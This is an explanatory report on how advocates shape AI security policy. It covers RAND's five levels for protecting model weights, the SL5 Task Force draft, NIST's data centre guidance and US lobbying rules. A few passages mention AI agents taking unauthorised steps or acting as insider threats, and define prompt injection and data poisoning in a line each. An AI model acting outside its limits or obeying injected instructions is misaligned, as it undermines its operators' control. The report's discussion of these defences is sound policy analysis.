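# How AI governance advocates shape security policy for AI

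## What AI security advocacy is and who does it

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the computers they run on against theft, tampering and misuse. In recent policy, it also includes containing the models themselves. Advocates are people and organisations outside government who try to change the rules on AI security, including companies, trade associations, charities and campaigners. They press legislatures for laws, but they also direct much of their effort at the agencies that write technical standards and the offices that decide what software a government may buy.

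The term "AI security" used to mean something narrower. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that early researchers mostly studied inputs designed to fool a classifier, or ways to keep an attacker from corrupting training data. Early models did one bounded job, such as recognising images or flagging fraud. Language models that write code and act with some independence greatly widened the field. Gekker and colleagues, who come from the research institute RAND, the security firm Irregular and several other organisations, now count five activities as AI security: protecting assets such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model), studying whether models make cyberattacks easier, writing standards, using AI in cyber defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

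Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether anything changed on the way. This catches accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, the sender needs to use a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack.

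The two definitions differ on how to classify a model that breaks its limits without an attacker's involvement. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, this is a safety failure because no person intended harm. Gekker and colleagues treat it as a security matter because the remedies (isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring) come from information security, and they want defenders to plan for an AI system that attacks the machines hosting it. Policy has mostly followed the broader definition.

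### Four separate concerns

Theft of model weights is the concern closest to ordinary espionage. Weights can contain the results of billions of dollars of research, and a thief who copies them gets a working model without the developer's external safeguards. Proposed defences include background checks on staff and hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs. RAND grades such defences on a five-level scale, based on the attackers they could stop.

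An attacker can also target the running system without stealing the weights. One method is data poisoning, or planting corrupt examples in a model's training data. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker words an input so that the model drops its filters or follows instructions its operator never gave.

Users can misuse a model without breaking into it. For example, a customer might ask for help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon and get it. Lin and colleagues place misuse on the border between safety and security because it may involve a flaw in the model, a hostile person, or both.

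An AI agent with access to files, passwords and other software can also take steps that nobody authorised. Defenders have to restrict what the agent can reach and detect when it acts outside its limits.

Advocates often bundle these concerns, though a remedy for one may be useless for another. Even perfect security for a model's weights doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to build malware. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so theft is not a concern, but misuse is still a considerable problem.

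### Who the advocates are

Research institutes such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produce analysis and recommendations. CNAS takes no institutional positions and says it "does not engage in lobbying activity", but its researchers make detailed requests of Congress and federal agencies.

Campaign groups openly advocate for particular decisions. Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in March 2024. The Alliance for Secure AI followed in 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign whose messages varied by political audience.

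Some nonprofits work mainly through technical projects and standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, most of them voluntary. In December 2025 it announced two AI centres that the nonprofit MITRE would operate, one of them devoted to protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats (MITRE, 2025). MITRE is so close to government that it is an advocate only in a loose sense, and it gains its influence by doing technical work.

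Trade associations speak for many firms. TechNet, which represents technology companies, led a coalition that urged the House of Representatives to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power. ARI backed the same bill, so industry and its critics sometimes agree on policy.

AI companies also advocate on their own behalf. Developers such as Anthropic negotiate agreements with governments and comment on draft rules. Firms that sell security services also have a stake in these policies. One such firm, Irregular, tests and audits AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, on audits, standards and adversarial testing, match what Irregular sells and could expand its market.

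Employees of AI companies sometimes disagree with their employers' positions or go further than them. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk.

### How the work goes

Advocacy usually begins with deciding which problem deserves attention. Gekker and colleagues did this more formally than most. They interviewed senior experts, held a workshop where 14 participants scored candidate priorities, and asked seven more experts how hard each would be to carry out. They then ranked the priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and the work already under way. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for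 importance, and a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Security standards, which many advocates work on, ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

Irregular's researchers helped design those interviews and that workshop. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full list of conflicts of interest and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the authors' firms. That is a serious safeguard, and more than most advocacy documents get, but the reviewers came in at the end and could not change who had taken part in the scoring.

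Advocates then have to turn a problem into a proposal, which, unlike a warning, asks a particular person or institution to take a specific action. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, asked Congress to protect AI whistleblowers and to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. It also asked the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fell short.

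Some advocates write definitions, clauses or whole bills themselves, because officials can do more with a draft than with an idea. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, prepared legislation partly so that Congress would have it available after a crisis.

Advocates then brief officials and legislative staff, usually more than once, because a single meeting rarely changes anyone's priorities. Access is uneven. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Advocates also testify to legislative committees, which puts their positions on the public record, where opponents can answer them.

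Coalitions help to persuade politicians that a request has support beyond one organisation. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, ARI collected statements from national figures, ran petitions and held a press conference with state lawmakers. But coalition members have to agree on wording. Around ten civil society groups once prepared a joint submission to an international consultation and left out any specific risk, because they feared officials would disagree with whichever risk they chose and stop reading. The French think tank CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

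An adopted policy still needs money, staff and detailed rules. Egan and colleagues wrote their report largely about this stage. The White House had published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and they judged that many of its initiatives lacked the authority or budget to go ahead. Following a policy through this stage is dull and seldom makes news, but if nobody does it, a requirement can be weakened unnoticed.

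### What US tax law allows

Many American advocates are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets their donors deduct gifts but limits lobbying. The IRS defines lobbying as attempts to influence legislation, which excludes the actions of executive, judicial and administrative bodies. A charity may therefore press NIST to change a draft standard, or ask an agency to rewrite its purchasing rules, without using up any of its lobbying allowance. It may also discuss policy in an educational manner. Under the IRS definition of direct lobbying, however, a meeting with an agency official does count if the official may help formulate legislation and the main purpose of the meeting is to influence that legislation.

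A charity that lobbies faces one of two tests. By default, the IRS considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, weighing the time of paid staff and volunteers as well as the money spent. This test has no fixed threshold, and a charity can lose its tax exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying.

Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 (12.5%) on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million may spend $1 million (1%). Charities reach the ceiling when they spend $17 million, so the rule is more restrictive for large institutes than for small groups.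 A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if the excess persists over four years. Private foundations cannot choose this test, and they pay tax on any lobbying expenditure under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

Some costs don't count toward a charity's lobbying limit, for example the cost of testimony that a committee chair requests in writing, according to *What is Lobbying* (2015), a guide to the rules.

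Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), have far more freedom than 501(c)(3) charities. The IRS allows them to make lobbying their sole or primary activity, provided that the legislation relates to their purpose. It also allows them to take some part in election campaigns as long as that is not their main activity, whereas 501(c)(3) charities may take none. Trade associations, under section 501(c)(6), can also lobby without a cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). However, donors to a 501(c)(4) generally get no charitable deduction.

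These rules shape what advocates ask for, at least in some cases. A charity near its lobbying limit has a reason to push for a standard or a procurement change instead of a bill.

### What advocates ask for, and how binding it is

Most proposals belong to one of six families.

| Family | What advocates want | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Specified protections for models, data and computers | Voluntary standard, which a law or contract may later require |
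| Audits | Outside experts check a developer's security | Contract, code of practice or statute |
| Incident reports | Developers disclose thefts, attacks and serious failures | Voluntary sharing scheme or statute |
| Purchasing conditions | Suppliers meet security terms before selling to government | Procurement rule |
| Chip controls | Limits on sales of advanced AI chips, or tracking of where they go | Export rule or statute |
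| Powers to stop a model | An authority can delay, restrict or withdraw a model | Statute or court order |

The same request can have much more force in one policy instrument than in another. Guidance is the weakest instrument because a developer can ignore it and face nothing worse than criticism. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The final text will advise evaluators but will not bind anyone.

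Voluntary agreements are a little firmer, because a named company has made a specific promise. Under the testing agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May 2026, developers frequently hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and government evaluators can test them in classified settings. This access is deep, but it depends on the companies' consent. Egan and colleagues doubted that consent would last, because developers have more to lose from openness as their models grow more valuable, so they wanted a compulsory scheme in reserve.

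Purchasing conditions bind only suppliers who want the contract, though they can be close to compulsory for a company with large government sales. Statutes and the regulations made under them bind everyone within their scope, but their effect depends on whether anyone checks compliance and what the penalties are. Under the EU's AI Act, fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

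A voluntary standard can become binding if a legislature writes it into law or a purchasing office copies it into a contract, so advocates and companies fight over standards that bind no one when they are published. Advocates also use the courts. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others under California's Unfair Competition Law to freeze new models, asking a judge to exercise a power that Congress had not given to any agency.

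### From "safety" to "security"

The officials whom advocates address changed their vocabulary in 2025. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence and intelligence community. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a statement that caused an argument.

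In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The American name dropped "safety" without adopting "security", but security featured throughout the centre's new tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", help industry with voluntary standards, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick also complained in the statement that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

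Critics in Britain objected that the change dropped harms that involve no attacker or weapon. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the move downgraded ethical considerations.

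Ten days after the announcement, Kyle replied in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said that the name matched what the team had always done, and that his department dealt with discrimination elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle (2025) also defended the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

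The first half of that reply is hard to reconcile with the record. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he asked it to cover risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, so its remit did narrow on paper, whatever its staff actually worked on. The second half is fairer, but a programme that supports solutions to bias is different from a team with access to frontier models and a mandate to test them for bias.

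In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI for military use too early, and wanted evaluators kept independent of industry partnerships. By contrast, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation argued in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute still focused too much on risk and should have become a hub for putting AI to use.

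Advocates worried about catastrophe were unsure whether their subject had been dropped too. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments verify claims about AI safety, treats the two renamings as part of a common drift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, while acknowledging that each had its own cause. But Kyle's statement leaves open the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves", and NIST's recent output includes practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. In MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Carson said that safety and security "go hand in hand" and that the work mattered more than the title. That was easier for ARI to accept than for the Ada Lovelace Institute, because ARI could restate most of its requests in terms of national security and a group concerned with discrimination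 could not.

The American centre has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one from June 2025.

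### How to judge influence

Whether advocates cause any of this is difficult to establish, and three tests help.

An advocate's request can have shaped a policy only if it came before officials settled on that policy. The relevant date is that of the official draft, which may be months older than the announcement. Meeting this condition proves little, since popular ideas have many early supporters.

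Matching text is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the match is unusual. Many documents call for "incident reporting", so sharing that phrase means little, but a shared odd definition, specific numerical threshold or distinctive list in the same order is much less likely to be a coincidence. Even then, both authors may have copied a third document, or an official may have told the advocate what the draft contained.

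Confirmation by officials is usually the best available evidence that an advocate influenced a policy. It may be a citation in the final rule, an agency's published response to comments, or a legislator's account of who drafted a clause. But officials also thank allies out of courtesy, and may leave out a source that would embarrass them.

The survival of the US institute shows how the tests work. In 2024 ARI backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to establish the institute in law, and in June 2025 the new administration kept the institute under another name. That sequence is consistent with ARI having had influence. But Lutnick's statement credits President Trump's direction and mentions no outside group, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that ARI itself attributed the outcome to support from lawmakers, industry groups and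 the public. On that evidence, ARI was one of many supporters of the institute, and perhaps not a decisive one.

An advocate's own claim of success is weak evidence, even when the advocate is honest. Groups need victories to show their donors. They see their own meetings but not their rivals', and every member of a winning coalition can truthfully say it took part. No group can observe what officials would have done without it. A charity with a lobbying limit, or an institute that presents itself as neutral, has good reason to play down its part in a bill instead.

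## Security levels for protecting model weights

Much of the vocabulary that advocates use for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5. Five RAND researchers wrote the report with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, now Irregular. By 2026 the levels appeared in company policies and a draft standard, and RAND was presenting its work at a NIST workshop on data centre security.

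The team chose weights over a developer's other secrets partly because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because few people need to copy them and a thief has to move terabytes of data, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's basic design.

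### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four others used to, so over half came from the industry that would have to apply the results. Six were government specialists in information security.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

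Next, the experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. These scores determined the security level at which each defence first appears. For example, if a method scores 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for stronger ones, and RAND suspected that many companies were not thinking about them.

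The rule gave a starting point, which the researchers adjusted over several rounds with the experts. The levels therefore rest on informed judgement, and nobody tested them by sending real attackers of each class against real developers.

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
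| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four layers |
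| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop. For SL5, the highest level, it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most of them.

### What changes for one developer

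A developer's newest model might fill two terabytes, and a researcher there might want to fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow set of examples).

At security level 2 (SL2), a researcher logs in with a hardware security key and works on a company server, because the weights may not be stored on laptops. The company encrypts the weights, logs who uses them and tracks copies on its network. These measures do little to stop a dishonest researcher. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

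At security level 3 (SL3), employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying them hard. Sensitive requests need approval from more than one person, and both staff and automated tools watch for unusual behaviour. The company cuts the number of people with access and moves the weights to dedicated machines. It also pays an elite outside team to try to steal the weights, including by methods available to an employee.

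At SL4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. It bans devices near the machines that hold the weights, vets its investors, and gives its security team the authority to resist pressure from other departments.

It also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave, and some arithmetic shows why. A thief needs a time equal to the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. Over an ordinary fast link of 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes take about 27 minutes. If hardware caps the outflow at 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes about 231 days, which gives defenders much longer to notice. A thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size still needs 58 days. The cap leaves room for roughly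 16,000 words of English a second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers and hopeless for a public chatbot with millions of users. (These figures are illustrative, as RAND left the exact limit open.)

At SL5, researchers work under supervision on a network with no outside connection. RAND made an exception for models in production use, because customers have to reach them, and recommended developing new hardware for them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

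RAND advised developers to get one level working properly before spending on the next. But it said a developer in a hurry should start early on the measures that take years, while still completing the lower levels. The most ambitious proposal so far to build on the levels starts from that advice.

### Uptake by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that promised stronger protection for more dangerous models. RAND noted that such policies lacked concrete security plans, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework later described its first step above ordinary industry practice as approximately RAND's level 3, and drafts of the EU's code of practice also referred to the levels. Google DeepMind's use of the scale in its own policy is the clearest evidence of influence in this case, because it leaves little doubt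 about where the idea came from.

It is much easier for a company to cite a security level than to reach it. RAND said its levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and a company that adopts a level in a voluntary policy can usually judge for itself whether it has met that level.

Outside estimates of developers' security levels appear to conflict. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. But the head of the SL5 Task Force, an advocacy project on the highest level, said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2. The two claims may refer to different companies or dates.

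*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an April 2026 incident in which an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group was able to use the model, which is different from copying its weights, but supplier access is among the things SL3 is meant to control.

### The AI Action Plan

The levels had no official standing in the United States when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by ANSI, which coordinates private American standards. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, were to lead the work and collaborate with industry and federally funded research centres, including some run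 by RAND and MITRE.

GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the facilities had to withstand the most capable state attackers. This requirement is close to RAND's definition of SL5, published a year earlier. But the match is too general to show that RAND was the source, because intelligence agencies were planning for hostile states long before anyone wrote about model weights.

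The recommendation was also narrower than its advocates might have liked. It appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". Taken literally, this covers the government's own computing and leaves out the commercial data centres where developers train their models. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the plan also does not formally bind federal agencies or anyone else.

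### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025, four months before the plan came out. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a 501(c)(3) charity. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 but does not ask them to adopt it now. The institute expects AI systems to automate AI research before developers reach SL5 on their current path.

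In March 2026 the task force published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which includes only requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that if developers start on these now, they could still have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay, a list of additions to an existing catalogue of security measures, called controls. Many high-security organisations already follow this catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53. NIST deliberately leaves blanks in it for organisations to fill. One control requires access vestibules, small rooms with two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues specify every entrance and exit of the area that houses protected systems. Another control requires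 checks for "unsanctioned information" as data moves between systems, and they fill in that blank with poisoned training data and attempts to jailbreak a model.

Together, the requirements describe a research lab that runs on a network with no outside connections, in shielded rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. Software can access the weights directly only inside "weight enclaves" on this network, each contained within one building. Hardware caps the data flowing out of each enclave, and anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Nobody may be alone in the protected area.

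Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of that protection, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so an AI company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers well before then.

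They say they do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. They also acknowledge that the rules on enclaves might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Although they regard a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat, this version has no measures specific to it.

The task force says its technical group includes about 100 people, among them security engineers from frontier developers. It thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, though it says that being listed does not imply endorsement. Three of the people it thanks (Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables) also appear in RAND's 2024 acknowledgements. The standard therefore builds on RAND's idea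 partly with help from the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that RAND was right. Some contributors also have a commercial interest, including staff of Irregular and the heads of Tinfoil and ZeroRISC, which make secure computing products.

### The NIST workshop

On 22 and 23 July 2026, NIST and the US military's high-performance computing programme held a virtual workshop on AI data centres. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of the agency's effort to develop standards and cites the Action Plan as the reason.

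Advocates featured prominently on the programme. In the session on standards, Lisa Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay and Jair Aguirre of RAND presented "RAND SL3 Standard". Another RAND speaker followed, and then Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI described a framework for a data centre security standard. The next day, Luis Cosio of the task force presented an adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules in a session that Tomlinson chaired.

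This gave the advocates valuable access to the officials doing the drafting, but it does not mean the officials adopted their proposals. NIST listed 19 talks apart from the keynotes and opening remarks. The task force and RAND each had two, while SMET.ai, a company not widely credited with shaping federal policy, had three.

NIST released its draft guidance on 27 July, four days after the workshop closed, so the workshop talks are very unlikely to have shaped it. If the task force influenced the draft, it did so earlier, through its March text or private contact. Any effect of the workshop would have to appear in a later version or another document.

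### What NIST's draft took up

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by NIST as Special Publication 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It looks for threats that the older guidance misses and suggests remedies. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

They divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. The access zone worries them most in some respects, because an AI data centre takes in questions from the public and data from outside, while a supercomputer serves fewer users. The threats they list include model theft, poisoned data, tampered chips, dishonest staff, and customers who query a model many times to train a copy. They also count AI agents as potential insider threats.

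| | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states | The most capable states | Several kinds, with no ranking |
| Scope | Theft of weights | Theft, tampering and disruption | The computing environment, including its reliability |
| Isolation | Separate network for weights at SL5, except in production | No outside connections | Physical isolation as an occasional option |
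| Limits on outgoing data | In hardware, from SL4 | In hardware, around each weight enclave | Optional, at some high-security sites |
| Staff | Insider threat programme from SL3 | Five tiers of vetting, two-person rule | Describes the threat, leaves personnel measures to other work |
| Status | Advice | Early draft of a voluntary standard | Draft of voluntary guidance |

The texts agree on many measures. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, which RAND's experts had overwhelmingly supported as the next step. They also recommend security built into the hardware, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. Security professionals already recommended most of these for other systems, so the agreement is little evidence of who influenced whom. The most specific overlap is the limit on outgoing data, which is central to the SL5 draft. Guo and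 Tomlinson mention it in one sentence, as something that some high-security sites can do, and don't specify a number.

The shared format is also weak evidence. NIST had already written an overlay for supercomputers, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, also recommends starting from NIST's catalogue and noting where AI equipment needs something different. Anyone who hopes NIST will adopt a text has a good reason to write it in NIST's format.

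NIST's omissions are more telling. The body of the draft mentions neither RAND nor its security levels, and it leaves out weight enclaves, the two-person rule and shielding against stray radio signals. This is partly because Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and personnel to a related project. Much of the SL5 draft concerns those subjects, so the task force may have more success with that project.

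Scope does not explain the missing levels, however, because Guo and Tomlinson could have graded protections for the computing environment by type of attacker. Their draft describes the threats, but not how much protection a data centre operator needs against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. RAND's main contribution was to connect threats to the protection they require. Guo and Tomlinson also write that AI data centres still have no established security standards, which suggests that they did not regard either RAND's levels or the task force's draft as an established standard.

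By law, NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the responsible officials approve. This guidance therefore would not by default cover the military and intelligence facilities named in the Action Plan, while private companies may follow it voluntarily. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley tells companies that the final version may later be included in federal purchasing requirements and contracts, as other NIST publications have been. RAND has separately studied how to get developers to adopt such standards.

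### How much is weight security worth?

The objection that affects developers most directly is the burden of strong security. RAND warned that SL4 demands far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels, and its experts disagreed over the details. Some insisted that weights could never be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered a cheap and powerful defence and others considered useless and very harmful to legitimate work.

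RAND proposed changing how people use the weights: if researchers can do most of their work through a restricted interface, many of them can keep working with a model that few can copy. This is convincing for experiments on a finished model, but less so for training across several sites, which the SL5 draft might rule out. Guo and Tomlinson describe companies that already link distant data centres to train a single model because one site can't supply enough power, cooling and space. A developer that followed the SL5 draft might have to stop doing this, while its competitors would not.

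The task force replies that it asks only for the option of SL5. That is a smaller request, but a shielded building and a chip feature that a supplier adds on request both cost money, even if the developer never uses them at SL5. The task force's case depends on how likely developers are to need SL5 at short notice, which requires forecasting AI progress and foreign espionage.

A company loses revenue if someone steals its model, but the public bears much of the harm if a hostile state uses it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. On this view, the government is responsible for the gap between what a company would sensibly spend and what the country needs. This seems right for SL4 and SL5, but the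 argument is weaker for SL2, which protects a company's own property from ordinary criminals.

Other critics doubt the threat, or doubt that defences could stop it. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, SL5 is a poor investment, because either SL3 is enough or even SL5 would do little against such an operation.

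RAND replied that known attacks understate the danger. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of such state operations they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The public evidence better supports the lower security levels. RAND cited two leaked models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Meta's model leaked after the company shared it with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access, so they are much stronger evidence for SL3's insider and supplier controls than for shielded rooms.

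RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Requiring SL3 would therefore be easier to justify than requiring SL5. The task force's proposal is also easier to justify than an SL5 requirement because it concerns preparation, and uncertainty about a threat can be a good reason to prepare for it.

Even if a model's weights are well protected, a rival can get the same capabilities in other ways. It can send the model thousands of questions and train a copy on the answers, or steal the research methods and train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to research methods and finds them harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of them. Advocates take this as a reason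 to protect more than weights. A sceptic could equally take it as a reason to spend less on weights, since protecting them achieves less when a rival has other routes. The answer depends on how much time and computing power those routes require, and for a state with few advanced chips, the weights may be by far the most valuable thing to steal.

The last objection is that stealing a closed model gains a thief very little if anyone can download an open-weight model that is about as capable. Advocates mostly accept this. RAND excluded published models from its analysis, and the task force's head limited the case in *Security* to closed weights. They reply that the best closed models are ahead of the open ones, and that protection is only as valuable as that lead. A lead of a few weeks would justify little spending, but a longer lead in a dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, could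 justify a lot because defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

The lead is likely to be largest for models that a developer keeps to itself, and the task force wrote its standard with those in mind. Thiergart and colleagues' main use case is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is valuable for its use inside the company. Such a model has no public users, so isolating it has fewer drawbacks. It would also be the model that a rival state most wanted to steal.

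## RAND's four ways to get developers to adopt security standards

RAND's security levels describe how well a developer should protect its model weights, but the 2024 report left open who would make developers reach them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), by a second RAND team, sets out four ways to do this, ranging from a federal regulator that could halt a training run to voluntary cooperation without penalties. The first three are compliance regimes, which combine security requirements with a body that checks whether developers meet them and a penalty for those that don't.

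RAND doesn't recommend any one of the four approaches. It says the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become, and on whether market pressure is enough to make companies careful. Officials with opposite views can therefore use the same report, but they have to make those two judgments themselves.

### Where the evidence came from

Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes in other American industries. They count seven but list eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, contractors with classified information, and defence contractors' networks. They chose these for variety and relevance to US policy, and warn readers not to treat them as best practice.

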